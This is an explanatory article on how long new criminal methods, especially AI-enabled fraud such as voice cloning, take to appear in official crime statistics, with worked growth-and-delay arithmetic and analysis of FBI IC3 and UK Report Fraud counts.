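# How long new criminal methods take to appear in official statistics, and what the delay means for judging AI misuse

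## How a new criminal method becomes a number in the statistics

Governments publish counts and estimates of crime, usually every quarter or year. These statistics draw mainly on records of offences reported to the police or similar bodies, and on surveys that ask a random sample of the public what crimes they have suffered. Both take time to produce and sort offences into existing categories, so a new way of committing fraud can spread for months or years before it is visible in the figures.

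The detection lag is the time between the first documented criminal use of a method and its first identifiable appearance in a given data source. It matters for AI-enabled crime, in which the offender used an AI system for some part of the offence, because a low count can mean either that few such crimes occurred or that many have not yet been identified in the data. The same problem affects claims about AI misuse, a wider term for any harmful use of an AI system by a person, whether or not it is a crime or is recorded as one.

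### One case from the phone call onwards

This example follows an invented victim, Ruth, through the real system in England and Wales in 2026. She is 71 and lives in Leeds. On Tuesday 14 April a caller who sounds exactly like her grandson tells her that he has crashed a car and needs £2,400 at once. She sends it by bank transfer. The caller used AI software to clone the grandson's voice from recordings.

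Ruth rings her grandson on the Friday and learns that there was no crash. Those three days are her discovery lag, the part of the detection lag before the victim or anyone else notices the offence. The discovery lag is much longer in other frauds, and victims who never notice the offence never report it. Offenders in cryptocurrency investment scams show victims invented profits, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how victims tend to discover the problem only when they try to withdraw their money. Reports of investment fraud in Britain rose 31% in 2025, which Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) attributes partly to when victims realise what has happened.

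Ruth tells her bank that afternoon, but she is embarrassed and doesn't contact Report Fraud until 22 May. Report Fraud is the national service that the City of London Police launched in December 2025 to replace Action Fraud. Those five weeks are the reporting lag, the time between noticing an offence and telling a body that counts offences.

Many victims never report the crime to the police, often for sensible reasons. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated from its survey for the year to March 2025 that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of the 3 million frauds that involved a loss, and that 70% of the losses were under £250. Someone whose card company has already refunded £80 has little to gain from filling in a police form. *Cybercrime*, a 2023 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), also lists unfamiliarity with cybercrime and fear for one's reputation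 as reasons for not reporting.

The dark figure is the number of offences that happen but never enter a given set of statistics. For fraud it is large. ONS estimated 4.5 million frauds from its survey for the year to June 2026, while victims made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, or about one for every thirteen estimated frauds. This ratio is rough because the two numbers cover slightly different people and dates. Estimates of a dark figure also depend heavily on how researchers make the comparison. *Crime Data and Criminal Statistics* (Maguire and McVie, 2017) describes a London survey of the 1970s that put unrecorded crime at eleven times the police figure. Later national surveys found three to four times as many offences as the police had recorded, once researchers matched the categories carefully.

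Ruth's report is still an allegation. Staff have to decide whether it meets the Home Office's counting rules, the official instructions on what to record as an offence. The delay here is now small, because in the first half of 2026 the City of London Police cut the average time for reviewing reports, deciding whether to pass them to a police force and updating victims from 37 days to five. But many reported crimes can go unrecorded at this step. Maguire and McVie cite survey-based calculations that the police recorded 62% of the crimes people reported to them in 2000–01, and 75% three years later, after a new standard told officers to take reports at face value. Those figures are old and mostly concern ordinary crime, so they are weak evidence about Report Fraud. If Ruth had told only her bank, the bank might have passed the case on through UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and the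 police would have kept it as an information report to support investigations.

Then the offence needs a code. The counting rules list 62 categories of fraud, according to *What we found*, by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation. In the 13 months to March 2025 the most common was "other fraud", which made up a quarter of all offences. People who used the old online form had to pick the category themselves, whereas Ruth answers questions. The police also planned for staff to be able to add flags to records in the new system, for example to note that the internet played a part. If no question or flag covers cloned voices, her case is recorded only as a fraud by somebody pretending to be a relative.

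Classification lag is the time before a counting body has a code, question or category that separates the new method from older ones. Mundane administrative problems can prolong it. The old British system was so hard and costly to change that during the COVID-19 pandemic staff could not ask victims whether a fraud was linked to the pandemic. ONS reported in December 2025 that the Home Office and the City of London Police had since paused a review of their cybercrime codes while they brought in the new service. In the United States, *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (National Academies, 2025) found that the closest fit for some cybercrimes in the main police database is still "wire fraud". The FBI's complaint centre uses a "descriptor" for AI, a label added to an ordinary crime type such as investment fraud. Its report on 2025 was the first in the centre's 25 years to include a section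 on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

Investigators might confirm how the fraud worked, for instance by finding cloning software on the caller's computer. But the caller may well be in another country. In a January 2024 parliamentary debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), a speaker cited a City of London Police estimate that over 70% of fraud against UK victims could have an international component. Even if investigators find the software, it may be too late for the statistics, because the police usually record an offence when they first hear of it and know least about it. The National Academies panel found this especially awkward for cybercrime, where it can take weeks or months to work out who was involved.

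The National Audit Office found that the number of frauds rose by 12% in the years after March 2017 while the number that led to a charge or summons fell by a quarter, the consumer group Which? reported. If prosecutors do charge Ruth's caller, the offence will probably be fraud by false representation, which covers most fraud. A conviction, perhaps years later, will be for the same offence whether the caller used a cloned voice or imitated one.

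Ruth's case can enter the statistics before a verdict. ONS published its figures for the year to June 2026 on 22 October, a little over six months after her phone call. The publication lag, the time between the end of a counting period and the release of its figures, was about 16 weeks. Her case appears only as one of the 348,944 direct reports, with no mention of voices. The City of London Police count reports in which victims name AI in a new annual assessment, but the first edition covers the year to March 2026, which ended two weeks before Ruth's call, so her case would have to wait for the next one. Detailed survey results can be slower still. The results ONS released in March 2026 included crimes from as far back as April 2023.

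These waits apply to a single victim, while the detection lag applies to a method as a whole. However fast individual reports move, the lag cannot end until a source can tell that method apart from others. How fast a method spreads also affects how low its early counts are.

### What the victim can see

Ruth knows that she made a bank transfer, and she could give the police the amount, date and account from her bank statement without understanding anything about the fraud. If the caller had instead sent her a well-written email composed by an AI system, she would have had no way of knowing that AI was involved. Method visibility is whether the person who reports an offence can tell which method the offender used, and it is often poor for AI.

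Ruth learns that her grandson did not ring, but she cannot tell whether she heard a voice clone or an impressionist on a bad line. In other cases the victim never hears the fake voice. The Cyber Helpline's *How AI Phone Scams Work* describes callers who pose as survey researchers, record the person who answers, and then use a clone of that person's voice to approve direct debits, often without the account holder's knowledge. ONS found that in 79% of frauds in its survey for the year to March 2025 the victim had no contact with the offender, so those victims had little chance to notice how the fraud was done.

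In *Social Media*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the British minister Jarvis (2026) put AI-enabled fraud at 0.2% of Report Fraud cases in 2025 and thought it "almost certain" that the true number was much higher, since victims are often unaware that an offender used AI. It does seem likely to be higher, though nobody knows by how much. In an earlier answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2025) acknowledged that there is no way to independently verify the AI use that people report, so some of those cases may be mistakes. More convincing AI clones also arouse less suspicion, so reports that mention AI could level off while its use keeps growing.

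### Where the figures come from

Seven kinds of source come up repeatedly in arguments about new criminal methods, and they pick up a case like Ruth's at different points:

- Police records are logs of the offences that officers accept as crimes. They cover many kinds of offence, but they miss whatever people do not report.
- Complaint centres are national bodies that take reports of online crime directly from victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, received just over a million complaints in 2025.
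- Court records cover charges, verdicts and sentences. They can contain a detailed account of the method, but only for offenders whom the police identified.
- Victim surveys reach crimes that nobody reported. The one for England and Wales leaves out businesses and people in care homes, student halls and prisons.
- Industry loss data come from banks, card companies and insurers. UK Finance, for example, collects monthly returns from its members on frauds that caused a financial loss.
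- Offender forums are online meeting places where criminals trade tools and advice. Researchers who read them learn what offenders are interested in, which may differ from what they go on to do.
- AI companies' own reports describe misuse that staff found on their systems. The staff can sometimes see an offender's requests to the AI, which a victim never can, but they know little about use of rival products or of models that people run on their own computers.

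Offender forums and AI companies' reports are candidates for leading sources, meaning sources that tend to show a new method before official statistics do.

### When a method starts

The length of the lag depends on the starting date. It could reasonably be when someone first demonstrates that a method works, when the first known crime using it occurs, or when it becomes common, if it ever does. Suppose researchers demonstrate a technique in 2019, a criminal first uses it in a documented case in 2021, it is widespread by 2024, and it appears in official figures in 2025. The lag is six years from the demonstration, four from the first documented case, or one from widespread use.

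The 2024 debate shows how easy it is to confuse these dates. The speaker passed on a warning from Which? that two AI chatbots, ChatGPT and Bard, could write convincing company emails, and invited colleagues to imagine cloned voice messages from loved ones. The warning was about what the tools could do, but people had already mentioned suspected AI when reporting frauds to Action Fraud in 2023. The government later counted losses of £0.69 million in those cases. The cases cover every kind of AI use, so they don't show when voice cloning fraud began.

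The lags below start at the first documented criminal use of a method, with a note where only another date is available. Starting at the first demonstration would include time before there was any crime to count, and starting when the method became common would require the figures that are missing. Criminals may have used a method for some time before anyone documented it, so the true lag may be longer than the measured one. If the first documented case comes from the source being assessed, that source's lag is zero by definition and therefore uninformative. A long lag is not a serious failing in a source if the method was rare for most of that time.

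### What a blank can mean

When a method does not appear in a table of offences, people often conclude that criminals are not using it, and sometimes they are right.

Another possibility is that criminals are using the method but the source does not count it yet. The Crime Survey for England and Wales left fraud out of its main count for decades to keep the figures comparable from year to year. When researchers added trial questions on fraud and computer misuse, they estimated 5.8 million of these offences for 2015–16, compared with 6.3 million offences of all types in the main count. Maguire and McVie suggest that if fraud and computer misuse had been included earlier, the survey might have shown crime rising rather than falling.

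A new method can also be counted under another name. Courier fraud, in which a caller poses as a police officer or bank official, had no code of its own in the British counting rules. A 2022 study by Correia, cited by the Office for Statistics Regulation, examined records that Action Fraud had filed as "other fraud" and found that courier fraud made up 36% of those it could code. Analysts can recover such cases by rereading the reports, but they need a survey or some other source to find crimes that victims never reported.

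Often nobody can tell which explanation applies. In *The United States Needs to Fill the Gaps in Its Crime Statistics*, the criminologist Janet Lauritsen recalls that when journalists and others asked how often a particular crime occurs and whether it is rising, she frequently had to answer "We don't know." Several explanations can also apply at once. Voice cloning does not appear in the main ONS bulletin of October 2026, although some victims had told the police about cloned voices by then. Other victims had presumably reported the same kind of fraud without suspecting a clone, and others had told only their bank.

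## Why early counts of a spreading method run low

The first counts of a new method are usually low because few offenders are using it yet and many of their offences haven't reached the statistics. Two explanations of the slow start, one from the study of crime prevention and one from the economics of cybercrime, differ over how it ends. How much late cases lower the count depends on how long they take to arrive and how fast the method is growing, and the effect is largest when growth is fast.

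### The crime harvest

The British criminologist Ken Pease describes a common sequence in The Engineer's *Crime fighters*. A company designs a product with little thought for crime, a "crime harvest" follows, and then somebody adds a fix, usually a partial one. His oldest example is the Penny Black postage stamp. Post offices cancelled it with a red ink that washed off, so Victorians cleaned their stamps and reused them. The Penny Red soon replaced it, and clerks cancelled the new stamp in permanent black ink.

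Pease also attributes the quiet period before a harvest to the lack of an established market for stolen copies of a new product while few people own it. On this account, early counts are low because there is little crime to count, and they stay low until the product is common enough to be worth stealing. This reasoning applies only loosely to fraud, because fraudsters take money and don't need a buyer for it. The nearest equivalent to product ownership is probably the number of potential victims who use a new service, such as a payment app.

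Paul Ekblom, then a Home Office researcher, saw the harvest as part of a longer contest. His *Future Imperfect* explains that offenders adapt to each countermeasure, preventers respond, and knowledge of what works goes out of date. One of his examples is a universal spanner, sold by mail order, that could undo the odd-shaped bolts protecting fittings in public buildings. He thought that waiting for a harvest before reacting was the worst option, scanning for new threats was better, and anticipating them was best. A longer paper by Ekblom, *From the Source to the Mainstream Is Uphill*, compares such scanning with the way doctors watch for outbreaks of disease. He wanted to shorten the time from a change in crime to its detection and then to a response, and the detection lag takes up the early part of that time.

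The best-measured crime wave in this literature is the cloning of American mobile phones. Criminals copied the identifying numbers of other people's phones and made calls on their accounts. In *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001) estimated that cloning and a related fraud cost about $800 million a year by 1995. They found that the industry's technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated both by the end of the decade, and they saw little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of phone fraud.

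*Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (RCR Wireless, 1999) reports trade association figures in which losses from all wireless fraud fell from more than $800 million at the end of 1996 to around $150 million in 1998. The industry had an interest in reporting a decline, and the article notes that people disputed it, but a fall of more than 80% is hard to explain by optimistic accounting. Half of the remaining losses came from subscription fraud, which the association expected to overtake cloning in 1999.

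The law changed more slowly. Congress passed the Wireless Telephone Protection Act, which dealt specifically with cloned phones, in April 1998, when the industry's losses were well past their peak. According to the US Sentencing Commission (2000), Congress acted because those losses were increasing.

Handset theft was a problem in Britain from the 1990s, but the national victim survey first included a set of questions about it in 2001–02, after a government study had found rapid increases (Farrell 2015, *Preventing phone theft and robbery*). Networks had begun to block stolen handsets by serial number, and thieves responded by changing the numbers, which Parliament banned in 2002. Farrell cites a 2008 estimate that at least 5% of British phones still had altered numbers.

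These cases support the claim that crime surges and the fix comes late. They are much weaker evidence about the quiet period before the surge, because they include only products that had a surge in crime. Nobody keeps a list of the products that criminals ignored, so we can't tell from these cases how often a quiet start leads to a surge, or how soon.

### The six stages of growth

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask what lets a criminal business start, grow and level off. Their framework has six stages. Applied to cloned-voice calls like the one to Ruth, they might look like this:

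1. Preconditions: cloning software is cheap, and people post recordings of themselves online.
2. Barriers to entry: the offender has to learn to use the software and find out whose relatives to call.
3. Pathways to scale: he could automate the calls, or run the fraud as a service for other criminals.
4. Bottlenecks: each payment needs a bank account to land in, and somebody has to move the money before the bank freezes it.
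5. Weak defence: the calls come from abroad, and the police have little to go on.
6. Saturation: rival callers work through the same families, and the families learn to hang up.

A method can get stuck at any of these points, and criminals also have trouble paying for growth. A malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to expand out of its own profits, as the framework's creators point out on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, add that criminal groups lose talent to the police and to better-paid legal jobs. They conclude that criminal innovations take a long time to mature and that many fail before they reach any scale.

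In Pease's account, a quiet early period tends to come before a surge, but under the six-stage framework it may last for years, and for many methods it never ends. *Silicon den* supports the framework with case studies, which are reasonable evidence of how growth happens but don't show what share of methods fail. More recently, Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums up to July 2026 and found that offenders had mostly fitted generative AI into existing schemes, though open forums reveal little about closed or professional groups.

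The two accounts are compatible if the barriers to entry determine how long the quiet period lasts. In a recent example from Hughes and colleagues, people who wanted fake sexual images of real women could for several years buy them from specialist sellers who knew how to get round the safeguards on AI image tools. In early 2026 the image generator Grok let ordinary users of the social network X make such images with very few restrictions, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform. This looks like a crime harvest of the kind Pease described, and it came when a company removed a barrier that had kept the practice small.

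### What a fixed delay hides

Both accounts concern the number of offences that criminals commit. The published count is lower again, because recent cases are missing from it.

Suppose that the number of offences per month doubles every d months, and that every case takes exactly L months to get from the offence to the published figures. The cases that arrive this month are then the ones that offenders committed L months ago. Since L months contain L/d doublings, the newest figure shows the following share of the current monthly rate:

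visible share = 2^(−L/d)

If offences double every 6 months and cases reach the statistics 18 months late, offences double three times during that delay, so the newest monthly count is one eighth of the current monthly number. For example, if offenders commit 800 offences this month, the new count is 100.

At the same rate of growth, a six-month delay for every case, roughly as long as Ruth's, would hide half of the current rate.

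Annual totals understate the current rate even more, because they average the latest month with eleven earlier ones. If offences double every 6 months, the monthly average for a year is only 54% of the rate at the end of that year. When ONS publishes its figures about 16 weeks later, that average is about 35% of the current rate. This gap would exist even if every victim reported the crime on the day it happened.

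### What varying delays hide

Real delays vary widely. A cardholder may notice a strange payment the same evening, while an investor may take two years to discover that his profits are fake. To allow for this variation, we can write growth as e^(rt), where t is time in months, r = ln 2/d is the monthly growth rate, and d is the doubling time in months. For a doubling time of 6 months, r is about 0.116.

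A case counted this month after a delay of u months happened when the monthly rate of cases was e^(−ru) times the current rate. The visible share is therefore the average of e^(−ru) over the delays of all cases.

For any given average delay, the share of cases visible in the statistics is lowest when all cases take equally long to appear. If cases double every 6 months and all take 18 months to appear, 12.5% are visible. In an extreme case where half appear at once and half take 36 months, the average delay is still 18 months, but 51% are visible. The prompt half contributes 50 percentage points and the slow half about 0.8. Prompt reports include cases from the most recent months, which have the most cases, so even a few of them raise the share a lot.

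A more realistic pattern is the exponential distribution, in which a case that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving next month however long it has already waited. Most cases then arrive fairly soon and a few take years. If the mean delay is m months, the chance density of a delay u is (1/m)e^(−u/m), and averaging e^(−ru) over it gives a simple result:

visible share = 1/(1 + rm)

With d = 6 and m = 18, rm is about 2.08 and the visible share is about 0.32. The table compares the two formulas.

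| Offences double every | Every case 6 months late | Exponential delays, mean 6 months | Every case 18 months late | Exponential delays, mean 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 25% | 42% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 6 months | 50% | 59% | 12.5% | 32% |
| 12 months | 71% | 74% | 35% | 49% |
| 24 months | 84% | 85% | 59% | 66% |

The pattern of delays matters a great deal when a method is spreading quickly but very little when it is spreading slowly. For a method that doubles every two years, even long delays leave less than half of the current rate uncounted.

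None of these percentages allows for the dark figure. Roughly one in thirteen frauds is reported directly to Report Fraud. If that ratio held for a new method with a visible share of 0.32, the latest reports would cover about one offence in 40. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is for all frauds combined, but it shows that the dark figure can matter more than the delay.

### Why the growth rate can still be right

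If growth is steady and the pattern of delays stays the same, the visible share is constant. The published figures are then too low by the same factor every time, so the ratio between any two of them is correct. For example, if the true monthly number rises from 800 to 1,600 in six months and the visible share is one eighth, the published figures rise from 100 to 200, which gives the correct doubling time of six months even though the counts are far too low.

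The recorded share of offences starts near zero and climbs towards its long-run value, because cases with long delays are missing in a method's first months. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 18 months and offences double every 6 months, the share is about 21% six months after the method starts and 28% after a year. The recorded number grows 2.7-fold in the second half of that year, while the true number doubles. The earliest figures therefore overstate growth as well as understating the number of offences.

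A new offence code distorts the recorded growth rate because staff take time to hear about it, understand it and remember to use it, and some keep choosing the old one. If offices apply the code to 10% of eligible cases in its first month and 80% a year later, the recorded number of offences rises eightfold even when the true number stays the same, and sixteenfold when the true number doubles. Once everyone uses the code, this extra growth disappears, and the method may look as if it has suddenly stopped spreading.

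Interviewers, by contrast, ask every respondent a new survey question from the first day, so the estimate starts at roughly the right level, with no earlier years for comparison. Counts under a new criminal offence can mislead in another way. Any count of cases under the 1998 American wording on cloned phones had to start at zero and could only rise at first, even though wireless fraud losses that year were far below their peak.

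Counts can also rise when victims learn the name for a method. After a wave of news stories about cloned voices, more people will mention cloning in their reports, and some of them will be wrong. The number of reports that mention AI could then rise quickly with no change in what offenders do.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formulas assume that growth is exponential, which no method can keep up for long. A method that started at ten offences a month and doubled every six months would pass the ONS estimate for all fraud in England and Wales in under eight years. Growth has to slow well before that, and under the six stages it often stops much earlier. When a method isn't growing, the delay doesn't make its current rate look lower. A low figure then means that the method is rare, or that its cases never reach the source.

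The multiplier needed to estimate the true scale from a small official number depends on the growth rate, so multiplying by eight is a mistake without evidence that the growth rate justifies it. Ekblom noted that both false alarms and being caught unawares can be damaging.

The error also reverses when a method declines, so late figures run too high. Wireless fraud losses fell from about $800 million to $150 million in two years, halving roughly every ten months. A source that ran 18 months behind would have shown about three and a half times the true rate during that fall. When a method levels off, late figures keep rising until they catch up with the last of the growth. Such turns are likely in the contest Ekblom describes between offenders and preventers, since a good countermeasure can end growth abruptly. He warned that forecasts from past trends miss this kind of break.

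Changes in the delay also distort the counts. If cases entered the count only after the City of London Police had handled them, the cut in handling time from 37 days to five would have added about 32 days' worth of cases to the figures for the first half of 2026, an apparent rise of about 18% with no additional crime. A lengthening delay has the opposite effect. If the delay is the same for every case and grows by one month over a year, that year's count will be about a twelfth too low. This could happen with AI, because victims may take longer to notice a more convincing fraud. Statisticians who know the usual pattern of delays can correct recent counts for late reports, but the correction will be wrong if the pattern has changed.

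The last difficulty is that a new method may replace an older one without adding crimes. Suppose offenders commit 10,000 email frauds a month, and the number written with AI doubles every six months, from 100 to 6,400 over three years. The total could stay at 10,000 throughout, with the same number of victims. A source that counts email frauds without identifying AI use would show no change. A source that identified AI use but ran 18 months late would show 800 AI-written frauds when there were 6,400. The 5,600 it missed, seven eighths of the AI-written frauds, would not mean 5,600 additional victims. The number written with AI could not double again in the next six months unless the total number of email frauds grew.

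## Police records and complaint centres

The FBI runs two national counts that could show a new kind of online crime. It compiles one from offences that police forces record and the other from complaints that victims send directly to its complaint centre, IC3. Both have been slow to separate new methods from old ones, and the police count has been much slower than IC3's.

### American police records

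The police count began in 1929, and local forces take part voluntarily. For decades it relied mainly on a summary system, in which forces sent totals to the FBI instead of details of each case. For seven serious crimes, including murder, burglary and car theft, they counted every offence they knew about. For most other crimes, including fraud, they counted only arrests. When one incident involved several offences, they reported only the most serious.

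Until 2021, according to the National Academies panel, a computer crime could enter these totals only as an arrest for fraud or for "all other offenses". If a hacker abroad had emptied 500 bank accounts in Ohio in 2012 and nobody had caught him, the summary totals would have shown nothing. The same would have been true if he had emptied 50,000, so a crime's absence from the totals does not indicate how common it was.

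The practice of recording crimes that use new technology under existing categories dates back to the first manual, in 1929, which gave misuse of telegraph and telephone messages as an example of fraud.

The FBI has had a more detailed system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), since the late 1980s. It holds a separate record for each incident, with room for up to ten offences and nearly 60 details. For many years, though, the FBI told police forces to file a computer crime under the closest ordinary offence. By 2013 it had widened wire fraud to cover computers and electronic messages. In 2014 its director approved separate codes for hacking and identity theft, and added "cyberspace" to the list of offence locations.

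Identity theft gives a rough measure of the classification lag. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began collecting consumer complaints in 1997 and soon afterwards gained legal authority to act as the national clearinghouse for identity theft victims. The police code for identity theft came about 16 years later. The full lag is longer, because identity theft existed before the Commission began working on it.

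Police forces also didn't all start using a code once it was approved. Many were still on the summary system, which had no place for it, and the FBI didn't retire that system until 1 January 2021. About a third of agencies then sent no data in the new format for 2021 or 2022. The police departments of New York and Los Angeles, the two largest in the country, did not switch in time. In 2022, only 9% of agencies in Pennsylvania and 8% in Florida reported in the new format.

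Lynn Addington, a member of the panel, searched the 11.2 million incidents in the public file for 2022 for two computer markers. One gives the location as cyberspace, and the other records that officers suspected the offender of using computer equipment. Where hacking was the first offence listed, 1,714 incidents had the location marker, 1,921 had the equipment marker and 823 had both, so about 2,800 had at least one. Some other hacking incidents presumably had neither, so this is not a full count of incidents under the hacking code.

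Victims reported losses of $10.3 billion to IC3 in the same year. IC3 received an average of 552,000 complaints a year over the previous five years, according to the GAO. The fairest comparison is with the roughly 202,000 police incidents of any kind that had a computer marker, which made up under 2% of the file. That is still well below half of IC3's average, although IC3 accepts complaints without an officer first deciding that a crime occurred.

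Missing agencies can't explain why the hacking numbers are so low, since the agencies that took part covered 73% of the population. The age of the code can't explain it either. Identity theft got its code at the same time, and about 30,500 identity theft incidents had at least one marker, roughly eleven times as many as for hacking. One plausible reason for the difference is that identity theft victims often need a police report to clear debts taken out in their names, while someone with a hacked email account has less to gain from reporting it to the police.

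The markers are also unreliable. Officers recorded nine shoplifting offences and 72 simple assaults as taking place in cyberspace, though FBI rules don't allow that location for either crime. The panel found some possible signal but considerable noise in the data, and wanted the FBI to rethink both markers.

Congress tried to fix some of this with the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act of May 2022, which requires the Department of Justice to develop a classification of cybercrime and add a cybercrime category to NIBRS. The GAO found that federal agencies still had no agreed definition of cybercrime a year later. The list of NIBRS codes that the panel published in 2025 has no cybercrime category. It also has no code for business email compromise, so police have to record it under a code such as wire fraud or "false pretenses".

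### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account and persuades somebody to send a payment to the wrong bank account. A typical victim is an accounts clerk who receives a normal-looking invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but gives new bank details.

IC3 was faster with business email compromise than the police were with identity theft, but it still took years. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015) draws partly on complaints dating back to 2009, and IC3 began tracking the scam separately on 1 October 2013. On these dates, the classification lag was about four years. The first public figures appeared in the FBI notice 15 months later, in January 2015. The total delay was at least five years, and longer if criminals were using the method before 2009.

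People were therefore filing complaints before the category existed. The category may have taken so long to appear partly because the scam had so many names. Victims and investigators had called it the supplier swindle, the bogus invoice scheme, CEO fraud and masquerading, among others. The FBI had called it the "Man-in-the-E-mail" scam, and changed the name partly because people confused it with an unrelated scam.

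The 2015 notice reported 1,198 American victims and about $180 million in losses over 14 months. An update that August, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2015), put the American total at 7,066 victims and announced a 270% increase since January. Both numbers are running totals from October 2013, so they cannot fall. The increase would have been large even if the scam had been shrinking slightly, because the second total covered about nine more months.

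Subtracting each total from the next gives a better picture. The later totals come from three FBI publications: the 2016 update of *Business E-mail Compromise*, *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, which runs to the end of 2016, and *Business Email Compromise* (2024).

| Period | New US victims | US victims per month | Other victims per month | Average US loss |
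| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2013 to November 2014 | 1,198 | 86 | 66 | $150,000 |
| December 2014 to August 2015 | 5,868 | about 650 | about 21 | $97,000 |
| September 2015 to May 2016 | 6,966 | about 770 | about 58 | $31,000 |
| June to December 2016 | 8,260 | 1,180 | 60 | $77,000 |
| 2017 to 2023 | 136,144 | 1,620 | 53 | $136,000 |

The monthly rates are approximate because the August 2015 and May 2016 notices don't give exact closing days. From August 2015 the losses also include money that criminals tried to steal but didn't get.

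### Spread or recognition

The number of American victims per month rose more than sevenfold around the time of the first notice, and by less than a fifth over the following nine months. A real increase in crime could explain this pattern, but so could victims learning a new label, since the January notice asked them to write "Business Email Compromise" or "BEC" in their complaints. Some of the 5,868 additional victims may also come from older complaints that staff relabelled, because the August total also starts from October 2013.

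The monthly number of foreign victims is the best evidence that reports rose because more people recognised the scam. It fell by two thirds while the American number was rising sharply, then recovered to a little below its original level and stayed there for years. The FBI described a global scam with victims in dozens of countries, so a sudden surge only in America is hard to believe. An American agency's warning, however, would mostly reach Americans. Still, offenders may have switched to American targets that winter, or foreign victims may have started going to their own police.

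The average loss fell from $150,000 to $31,000 in under two years, which is also what one would expect if firms had always reported big thefts and had begun to report small ones and near misses. American victims per month rose ninefold between the first period and the third, while the money at stake per month rose from about $13 million to about $24 million. This evidence is inconclusive, because the monthly sum had reached $63 million in between and a few very large cases can change it a lot. The FBI also widened its definition of the scam in early 2016 to include thefts of staff tax forms, many of which involve no payment.

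Most of the 2015 jump therefore looks like recognition, though the figures don't allow a precise share.

The later growth is easier to believe because the label was well established by 2017 and complaints kept climbing. In 2025 IC3 received 24,768 complaints, with losses of $3.05 billion. That is about 2,060 a month, roughly three times the rate of mid-2015. Part of the rise comes from IC3 merging the scam in 2017 with similar attacks on individuals' email accounts.

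The FBI's headline totals of "$5 billion" in the 2016 figures and "$55 billion" in the 2023 figures combine IC3 complaints with bank filings and police reports. Complaints alone accounted for about $2.2 billion and $21.7 billion.

### The first AI count

The FBI released its first separate count of AI-related complaints in early April 2026 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). IC3 labelled 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related, or 2.2%. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses, or 4.3%.

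IC3's AI count came about 40 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That interval is only a stand-in for the detection lag, because the release date is not the date of the first crime. British victims were mentioning suspected AI by 2023, which would make the American lag up to three years. The FBI warned the public about AI in financial fraud in December 2024, but IC3 did not record an AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet.

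The FBI defines its AI label loosely, as meaning that the information in the complaint contains a reference to AI. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition does not require evidence that the offender used AI.

This biases the count in both directions. Unnoticed AI makes it too low, as in Britain. But a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" will mention AI even if the offender built the scheme without it, and so might somebody who asked a chatbot whether an email was genuine. The published tables don't show how many complaints are of this sort.

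The share of complaints that mention AI varies a great deal by crime type:

| Crime type | Complaints in 2025 | AI-related | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence or romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
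| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The two lowest shares belong to crimes that depend mostly on written messages. The FBI points out that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails in an executive's name, yet only 135 business email compromise complaints mention AI. This could be because victims can't tell when AI wrote an email, or because fraudsters rarely use AI for a two-line payment request. Investment fraud has a high share partly because victims can notice a fake video of a celebrity, and partly, no doubt, because of the trading robots.

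AI-related investment losses were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters used no AI.

The number of frauds in which an offender used AI is very likely higher than IC3's count. SecureWorld calls the $893 million in losses a floor, but that is less certain, because IC3 counts a victim's whole loss as AI-related even if AI supplied only one profile picture in a scheme that would have worked without it. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because so many AI-related complaints are about investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI.

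The AI-related complaints listed by crime type add up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868, or about 40%, without a listed type. About a quarter of all IC3 complaints also lack one.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) can detect new criminal methods quickly when victims can see them. In 2025 it identified 63 new variants of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays), about five a month. Victims can see these attacks because ransomware gangs usually leave a note, and they often name themselves in it.

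### Report Fraud's first assessment

The British count is far smaller. The City of London Police published the first annual assessment from Report Fraud in September 2026. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing an investment.

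The assessment rests on victims' own accounts, which also mention cloned voices, manipulated images, fake websites and chatbots.

A fivefold rise in a year means doubling about every five months. The police present it as a sign that criminals are increasingly exploiting the technology, and it may be. But reports in the last four months of the year came through the new service, with different questions, and news coverage may have led more victims to mention AI. Unlike in the American email scams of 2015, the average loss rose, from about £6,200 to £10,000. One would not expect that if victims had merely started to report smaller cases. But with only 193 reports in the first year, a few large investment losses could account for the higher average.

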